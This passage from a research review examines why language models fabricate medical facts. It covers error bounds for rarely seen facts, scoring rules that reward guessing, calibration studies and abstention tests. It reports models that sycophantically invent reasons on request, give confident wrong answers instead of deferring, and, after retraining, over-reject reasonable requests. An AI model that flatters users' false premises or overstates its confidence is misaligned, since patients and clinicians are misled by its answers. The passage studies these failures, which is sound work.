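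It works by comparing writing with judging. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true training texts and half are random members of *E*, and a judge has to label each item valid or false. Any language model can act as the judge if we label a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The share of false texts among those the model writes is err, and the two are related as follows:

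$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The judge can make a mistake by accepting a false text. This happens when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model will write it at least that often. The same mistake adds only half of 1/|*E*| to the misclassification rate, because the false texts together make up half the test. Mistakes of this kind therefore add at least twice as much to the rate at which the model writes false texts as to the misclassification rate.

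The judge can also wrongly reject a true text because the model gave it too little probability. If the model matches its training text well overall, it still writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training text. True texts can account for only a little of this writing, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be false. The correction |*V*|/|*E*| comes from this limit on true texts, and it is small when each question has many wrong answers and few right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates.

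The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts it assigns a probability above 1/|*E*| and the share of training text that these texts make up. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of miscalibration, but it does not measure the confidence that a model states with an answer. A model could write "I am certain" before every false date and still have a δ of zero. So could a model that had learned nothing and gave every plausible text the same probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two figures differed, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down together would improve the model's predictions.

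### Facts that appear once

The inequality shows that a model will generate errors wherever it cannot tell true texts from false ones. This is bound to happen with arbitrary facts, because no pattern lets anyone work out the ones they have not read. To estimate how many such facts a model has never met, Kalai and colleagues use a method Alan Turing devised. If many items in a sample occur exactly once, the sample probably missed many more. For example, an ecologist who has caught most of her butterfly species only once can infer that many species remain uncaught.

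Suppose the training data hold *N* questions with their answers, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the share of these that concern a question answered exactly once. In a simplified setting with one right answer per question, chosen at random, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*.

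A made-up example shows how the theorem applies to drugs. Many texts warn that taking warfarin and aspirin together raises the risk of bleeding, so a model has many chances to learn this. Other drugs are so rarely used together that only one case report mentions the combination. Suppose a training set has 100 million answered questions about how many days to leave between two drugs, each with 365 possible answers, and 20 million of the questions concern a pair that appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. The corrections for wrong answers and for sample size subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a base model with a δ of zero would give a false answer at least 18% of the time. If every pair were as well documented as warfarin and aspirin, the singleton rate would be zero and the theorem would set no minimum error rate.

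The sample-size correction grows as the training set shrinks. With a million questions it would be about 12 points instead of 1.5, and with 10,000 it would be about 90, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The theorem is compatible with a model that correctly recalls every fact it has read only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learning procedure that memorises every answer in the training data and errs only on questions whose answers were not in that data. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because the number of facts seen once indicates how many are missing. On those questions, the procedure abstains exactly as often as the people who wrote the training text would. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would therefore not solve the problem, because the model would learn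 how often people decline a question, not when it lacks the answer itself.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that learned 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have produced more than 50%, but the theorem allows a lower rate when miscalibration is higher, and miscalibration also rose. The researchers then repeated as little as 5% of the training data to make the models deliberately overconfident about those examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations tested on larger language models with biographical text.

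These results support the theory, but only in small, artificial settings. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and affiliations match those of two of the people who proved the theorem, so the review was not fully independent.

Some errors need a different explanation. The citation studies showed that models often invent references, yet Kalai and colleagues would expect most publications to appear many times in training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Similarly, a model that processes text in tokens is poorly suited to counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

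### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline. According to Kalai and colleagues, several post-training methods reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They attribute the remaining errors to how developers test models. Accuracy scoring gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

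Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential evaluations, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to mark replies out of ten. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

Ranking models by accuracy can put the less reliable one first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined so many questions. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time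 and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Let *L* be the penalty for an error, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of an answer is

$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). For a guess with a 60% chance of being right, the score changes as follows.

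| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (*t*) | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy scoring) | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With *L* = 9, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0, so a guess that looks worthwhile on an ordinary exam loses three points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then take the penalty into account, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

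They tested this on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows the safeguard's effect when the question stated no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are differences between two published scores, so they may be off by a point.

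| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where it picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

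The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means fewer than three quarters of the model's answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. It does not show whether developers have rejected safeguards for this reason, or how much of today's fabrication results from it. Scoring also affects models more directly, because many developers now use the same kind of scoring as a reward during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on correctness, a confident wrong guess receives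 the same reward as an abstention. It cites evidence that such training worsens calibration and increases hallucination. Some researchers now reward calibrated confidence instead.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also state something false that contradicts what it has learned. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly. They then sent the models requests that treated the two names as different drugs, similar to "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". Tylenol is acetaminophen, so a model that gives reasons has to make them up.

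GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, and Llama 3 70B rejected the most, 21. Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance to sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* traces sycophancy to training on human feedback. People rate replies during this training, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model can easily seem helpful by assuming that the user is right.

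Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the prompt included permission to reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When it also included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, both models rejected 47 and gave the right reason. Such a reminder will seldom help in practice, because the user would have to know in advance which fact in the question is wrong.

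Permission to refuse raised GPT-4o's rejections from 0 to 31 without adding any information about drugs, so much of the problem must have been a habit of doing as asked. Complying may not mean that a model accepts the premise, though, since it could treat the request as a writing exercise, like an advertisement or one side of a debate. Either way, a patient who doesn't know that the two names refer to one drug would be misled.

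The researchers also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B further on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. Of 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12 before this training and all 100 after it, 79 of them with the correct reason. The training also worked on requests about singers, writers and places, and scores on general and medical exams hardly changed. The figures suggest that it caused some over-rejection, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it did not. Of 20 reasonable requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and the retrained Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Twenty requests are too few to measure the rate of over-rejection precisely, but a medical assistant that turned down a quarter of reasonable requests would frustrate many users.

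All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. The experiment still shows that a model can hold the relevant fact and write the opposite, which the theory of rare facts cannot explain.

### Familiar names

Researchers have also looked for the source of fabrication in a model's internal computations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing well enough to recall facts about it. They could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not, by artificially strengthening these patterns. They found the patterns in a base model, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the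 chat version, so post-training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the default and the model answers. When the name is unknown, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays in place. When researchers switched on the "known answer" signal for Batkin, the model fairly consistently claimed that he played chess.

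Such misfires also occur without any intervention. If the model recognises a person's name but has learned nothing else about them, the familiar name can still suppress the default, and the model produces a plausible answer. Anthropic's examples are people, so extending this to drugs is a guess, but a question about a rare interaction of a well-known drug also combines a familiar name with a missing fact, and the name might suppress the default in the same way. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

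In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

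This difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of the components, typically about 5%. Components in the early layers made an answer more likely, and components in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly to change the outcome.

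Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. An average AUROC of 0.81 can't establish that on its own, because the signal may have been missing on the questions where the model went wrong. Better evidence comes from a small classifier they trained on the activity of these components. It decided when to abstain 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did, so the models contained useful information that did not affect their final choice. Amplifying the components that favour abstention barely reduced the unsupported answers, even at 1,000 times their normal strength, so making a model more cautious overall is evidently not enough.

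### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can also remove a useful warning sign. If a model is asked the sotorasib question ten times and seven answers name G12C, its confidence can be measured as 70%, the share of answers with the most common meaning, regardless of wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are well calibrated on this measure. Among questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, about 70% of the majority answers are right.

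Nobody trained the models to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration follows from pretraining. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, and pretraining tends to make easy improvements of this kind. To make this adjustment, the model needs some indication, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give a particular answer. The researchers have proved only parts of this explanation, but they used it to predict where calibration would fail, and their experimental results matched the predictions.

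One study tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, broke the calibration. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also broke it, because a model can't easily predict its answer before it has worked through the problem.

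An earlier paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), also reported that a model trained on human feedback looked very miscalibrated, because the training had concentrated its probability on the replies that earned the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probability out again, largely fixed this on several tests. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that changing the temperature could not correct. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased.

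Kalai and colleagues claim that a model which does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration in the sense of δ, so their claim is compatible with these findings. A model that declines every question it can't answer is better for doing so, even though its δ rises because its output no longer matches the mix of texts that people write. When the model does answer, its confidence can still match how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damages this agreement between confidence and accuracy, which has no benefit for clinicians.

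The assistants people consult have all been through post-training, and many now reason at length before answering. If the pattern holds for medical questions, then when such a model gives the same diagnosis in seven out of ten answers, we can't conclude that the diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right.

### How far the theory applies to medicine

Kalai and colleagues built their theory on birthdays and similar facts, and SimpleQA includes questions such as which years a Mexican politician was vice president. Medicine also has facts that can't be inferred from others, such as an article's identifier, the number of patients in a trial and the exact dose reduction for a rare pair of drugs. But much clinical knowledge follows patterns. If one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another, the second drug's level tends to rise, and a model could infer this for a pair it has never read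 about. The singleton rate could therefore overstate the errors a model makes on questions that can be answered from pharmacological principles.

The theorem's usefulness also depends on how many wrong answers a question has. "How many days should I wait between these drugs?" has many, so the theorem applies with little correction. "Can I take these two together?" has only one, so the correction for wrong answers exceeds 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues have another result for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well a given type of model can separate right from wrong options, which nobody can determine from the training data.

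Kalai and colleagues' minimum rate of false answers assumes error-free training text, but real medical text contains outdated guidelines and retracted trials, and they expect such errors to raise the rate above that minimum. However, *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains. Under that definition, a model would be hallucinating if it correctly inferred a new interaction, but not if it repeated a withdrawn recommendation.

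The argument about incentives applies more easily to medicine, because medical exams with an answer key also give no credit for abstaining. The first study by Omar and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Its one-line caution cut errors by a third without adding any medical knowledge, so at least that part of the problem lay in how the models responded to uncertainty. Missing knowledge, sycophancy and misleadingly familiar terms may all have contributed to the remaining errors.

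The right penalty for errors depends on the clinical question. The scoring rule above does not penalise abstaining, which is reasonable when a pharmacist can look up the dose a minute later. In an emergency with nobody else to ask, abstaining can also do harm. If an abstention loses *a* points, answering is worthwhile when *p* exceeds (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9, raising *a* from 0 to 4 lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. Someone with medical judgement has to choose *L* and *a* for each use, and a model can apply them only if it can reliably estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

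## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

The simplest way to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right is to ask the model, which any user can do without access to its internal probabilities. But a model generates "90%" the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ensures that nine out of ten such answers are right. Researchers can measure how well stated confidence matches accuracy, known as calibration, by checking the answers against an answer key. Only a minority of studies report it, according to *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review.

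### Ways of asking

Researchers can ask a model for a numerical confidence rating together with its answer or in a second prompt afterwards. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked each model for the correct letter together with percentages for the four options that added up to 100. Boie and colleagues used a second prompt. This lets the model rate a finished answer, but its input then includes its own explanation of why that answer is right, which might raise the rating.

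The wording of the prompt can also affect the confidence a model reports. Boie and colleagues told the models to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain, so a model that took "rate the uncertainty" literally would give a doubtful answer a high number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by asking for a probability and explaining that 100 meant certain and 25 meant a blind guess among four options. Even small changes in format can shift reported confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) found that a small OpenAI model reported about three points less confidence when the prompt listed the possible diagnoses by name instead of by letter.

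Most users never ask for a number at all. They judge an answer's certainty from its wording, which is harder to score.

### Exam questions

Boie and colleagues put their 2,000 exam questions to six models and collected 12,000 answers. Each number in the table is an average over the 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
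| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. GPT-5-mini was exactly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 50% higher. The difference in ECE between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter, since each model's ECE varied far more across specialties.

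Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model was the best calibrated. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions and found that the larger ones also generally gave more reliable confidence ratings when asked for them.

An ECE is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so these ECEs are not rates of confident errors, though Boie and colleagues read them that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.060 but got 11.4% of the questions wrong. If it gave most of those wrong answers with high confidence, its rate of confident errors was well above its ECE.

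The rate can also be far below the ECE. Nazzal gave GPT-5.5 short invented case descriptions and asked whether each patient had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model answered all 108 scorable prompts correctly with an average confidence of 78.6%, so its ECE was 0.214, more than three times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the table.

Measuring the rate of confident errors requires choosing a threshold, such as 90%, and counting the wrong answers given with confidence above it. A clinician would learn more from this count than from the ECE about the risk of relying on answers that a model rates as nearly certain.

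### Differences between specialties

The expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues conclude that a clinician may face a higher risk of confident errors in preventive medicine than in dermatology.

That may be true, but it does not follow that the models are better at estimating whether their answers about skin disease are right. Skin also had the highest accuracy of the 20 specialties, and social and preventive medicine had the lowest. If a model reported 95% confidence on every question and got 93% of skin questions and 80% of preventive medicine questions right, its ECE would be 0.02 for skin and 0.15 for preventive medicine, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either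 specialty. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for question difficulty.

A hundred questions per specialty is also a small sample for measuring calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right about 90% of the time, and its answers fall evenly into four confidence bins of 25. By chance alone, the accuracy in each bin will differ from the confidence by about five percentage points on average. Because the ECE is calculated from the absolute size of each gap, these differences do not cancel out, and the model's ECE will average about 0.05 instead of zero. If all 100 answers fall into one bin, it will average about 0.024. Averaging over specialties or models does not remove this inflation. Some of the 0.041 for skin and some of the 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore noise. The 0.141 for social and preventive medicine is too large for chance to explain, but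 comparing the best and worst of 20 noisy values exaggerates the difference between them.

Faults in an answer key can also look like overconfidence. If the key is wrong or the question has two defensible answers, a model can be justifiably confident in an answer that is marked wrong. In Testoni and Calixto's results, DeepSeek-R1-70B got 93% of clinical psychology questions right but only 31% of questions on speech and language pathology, where guessing would get 25%. None of the ten models exceeded 35% in that specialty. Such an abrupt drop in every model could come from the questions or their key as easily as from missing knowledge.

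Boie and colleagues recommend that researchers report calibration for each specialty. This is good advice, but it requires larger samples, because halving the noise in a calibration estimate takes about four times as many questions.

### Right answers and wrong answers

A model's stated confidence can help a clinician decide which answers to check only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Omar and colleagues tested 12 models and found that average stated confidence was barely lower for wrong answers (74.4%) than for right ones (76.1%). The table shows six of the models.

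| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5% | 76.4% |

Omar and colleagues report that the largest difference between a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers was 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, but their table lists a difference of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

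The ratings varied so much from answer to answer that the small difference in averages is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, nearly three times the difference between its average ratings for right and wrong answers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

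The weaker models in this test tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its confidence in its right answers. They were also overconfident. GPT-3.5, for example, reported 82% confidence on average but got fewer than half of the questions right. The two best models were underconfident. GPT-4o's average confidence was 63%, about 11 points below its accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was about four points below its accuracy. The main fault of these two models was that their confidence ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

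Omar and colleagues' 1,965 questions consist of 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each by GPT-4. The three versions of a question are not independent tests, so the sample is effectively smaller than 1,965. Most of the models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier.

Similar results come from a test in which chatbots read heart tracings. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong, while Gemini's averaged 93.9% and 92.7%. Differences that small give a cardiologist almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

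### Models released in 2026

The newest medical results are more encouraging, but the tests were narrow. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro the case details and a photograph for each of 200 patients. Every patient had one of four rare diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, and the models had to choose which one. The models gave a probability for each disease and separately rated their confidence as low, moderate or high.

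| Stated confidence | Claude Opus 4.7: answers | Share right | Gemini 3 Pro: answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 22.2% | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 97.9% | 72 | 72.2% |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 100% | 128 | 93.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 got 92% of the cases right and Gemini 3 Pro got 86%. Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) was much better, at 0.083 against Claude's 0.251, but Claude's confidence was more useful for finding errors. A specialist who reviewed Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 errors. The specialist would have had to review 72 of Gemini's answers to find 20 of its 28 errors, and the other eight carried high confidence. Claude's poor ECE came largely from underconfidence. It rated 94 answers as moderately certain and got 92 of them right.

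This result may not carry over to other illnesses. Twelve of Claude's 16 errors were the same mistake, taking one of the four diseases for another, so its low confidence ratings may only show that it recognised one difficult distinction. The paper describes the cases as consecutive, but exactly 50 patients had each disease, which is very unlikely without some selection. In ordinary practice, a patient may have a disease other than these four.

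In Nazzal's test, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, was underconfident overall, getting 93.5% of the scorable prompts right with an average confidence of 78.4%. The exception was a group of cases that pointed moderately towards Alzheimer's disease but also included signs of depression. The model was overconfident on these, getting four out of nine right with an average confidence of 72.8%. Nine answers are very few, particularly as they came from only three cases, each presented in three formats. Still, the result is relevant to clinical use because a doctor might want a second opinion on a patient with mixed signs.

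Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* compared 15 models on 200 unpublished questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts the models could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had the worst, 0.367. Answering at random and reporting 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including Flash-Lite, so recent models do not always give sensible confidence ratings.

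One human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues take this to mean that the best models can match or exceed a person's calibration. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With that accuracy and a constant 70.5% confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.705 × 0.295 ≈ 0.208, so varying the confidence roughly halved the score. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, and its varying confidence lowered that only to 0.103. On this evidence, the volunteer was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

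Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. This result and those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 suggest that some 2026 models report too little confidence. However, a model that reports low confidence may still answer when it should defer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CliniCARE-Bench* that all 16 systems they tested on patient records were more prone to give a verdict when they should have deferred than to defer when they should have given one.

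### Answers in free text

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended questions that patients might ask about their scan reports. They took 200 reports from a Boston hospital and generated ten questions about each, using categories based on posts from an online medical forum. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. The models gave 12,000 answers in total, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked each answer as accurate, as incomplete or ambiguous, or as seriously wrong.

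The models' confidence ratings had almost no relation to the quality of their answers. The highest correlation for any model was 0.124, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This is partly because the ratings hardly varied. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69% of its answers a 10. Of the answers that GPT-4o mini rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers.

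Shin and colleagues emphasise that the models gave 88% of the most serious errors a rating of 8 or higher. The models rated nearly all their answers that highly, which makes this figure less informative. The paper's published rates imply that GPT-4o mini gave an 8 or more to about 99% of all its answers and 94% of its serious errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shares were about 97% and 62%. A low rating from Claude therefore indicated a higher risk of serious error, but Claude gave low ratings so rarely that the correlation stayed close to zero.

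It is also unclear which answers were seriously wrong. The paper's main text counts 146 such errors, but its abstract and table give 131. Radiologists checked a sample of 1,200 answers, of which Gemini had marked 17 as seriously wrong. They agreed with Gemini on only three and judged 11 fully accurate. If the other answers Gemini marked as seriously wrong are similar, many of the supposed confident errors were good answers that deserved a high confidence rating. The weak correlation also depends on Gemini's marks, and unreliable marks would make any confidence rating look worse than it is.

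Good calibration on multiple-choice exams may not carry over to free text. On these exams, one of the listed options is correct, so a model can sometimes reach the answer by ruling out the others. In free text, it has to produce the answer without that help. A study can ask for long answers without testing this. Testoni and Calixto had their models write at length, but the models still saw the options, and only the chosen letter counted.

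A single confidence figure is also less clear when it covers a whole paragraph. Suppose an answer about a new medicine contains ten claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A model that reported 98% would be well calibrated for single claims but overconfident about the answer as a whole. The prompt and the marking scheme both have to specify whether the figure applies to each claim or to the whole answer. An answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose is partly correct, and markers may reasonably disagree about its score.

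A model can also improve its chances of being right by giving less detail. "You may need an antibiotic" is more likely to be right than a statement that names the drug, the dose and the number of days. Two models could therefore be equally well calibrated while one gave much less useful advice. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure this difference because it fixes the level of detail.

The limited evidence from free-text answers mostly points to overconfidence. Besides the radiology results, *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites an earlier study of open-ended clinical scenarios in which models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

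### Confidence in the wording

Shin and colleagues write that the models delivered serious errors with "absolute linguistic authority". They measured the models' confidence ratings from 1 to 10, but report no scores for how certain the answers sounded. The two can differ, since a model could write a firm paragraph and then, when asked, rate it 6 out of 10.

One of the examples shows how wording can cause harm. A scan report described a new blood clot, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet left it out and told the patient that a spot on the liver had not changed, "which is reassuring". A patient who read only that answer would have had no reason to ask for a confidence rating.

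To measure the confidence expressed in a sentence, researchers have to translate words into numbers, for example by asking several people what probability they understand by "likely". They can then calculate an ECE as usual, but readers interpret such words differently, and a sentence can contain more than one claim. A simpler method is to compare how often hedged and unhedged statements are right. Counting hedges alone does not show whether the hedging was appropriate. Claude Opus 4.5's frequent hedging in the orthodontic study was appropriate because the questions were about things that do not exist, but the same amount of hedging about real treatments might have been a fault.

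If a chatbot ends every reply with advice to consult a doctor, the advice may be sensible, but like a constant confidence number, it doesn't help a reader tell a sound reply from a bad one. Hedges are more useful when they apply to particular claims. With a rating of 80% for the whole answer, a pharmacist can't tell which part to look up, but one who reads "The drug is right for this infection, but I am unsure of the dose in kidney disease" knows to check the dose.

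The five chatbots in the BMJ Open audit rarely hedged, so readers could not have told from an answer's tone whether it was problematic.

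## Do models hold back when the question cannot be answered?

A model that is unsure of an answer can decline to give one. What it should do instead depends on why it cannot answer.

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge. If it has never learned which protein sotorasib targets, it should say so, and the user can look the answer up. The question may also leave out necessary information. Even an expert can't name the cause of a stomach ache from the words "my stomach hurts", so the useful reply is to ask about other symptoms or suggest a test. In a multiple-choice exam, all the offered answers may be wrong. For example, a model may have learned that sotorasib targets G12C but be asked to choose between G12D, EGFR and BRAF. It should then reply that the correct answer is missing.

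Researchers seldom know what a model was trained on, which makes missing knowledge hard to test for. Griot (2025) used language models to write textbooks and exam questions about the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. The aim was to separate memorised knowledge from reasoning, but researchers could also use an invented organ to test abstention, since no model could have learned about it from real medical texts. Most abstention tests start with an ordinary exam question and remove something from it.

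### Exam questions without the right option

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 questions from MedMCQA, the exam collection that Boie and colleagues also used. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted it as a correct abstention if a model chose this option and as a hallucination if it chose any other. The percentages in the two middle columns are shares of all 500 questions.

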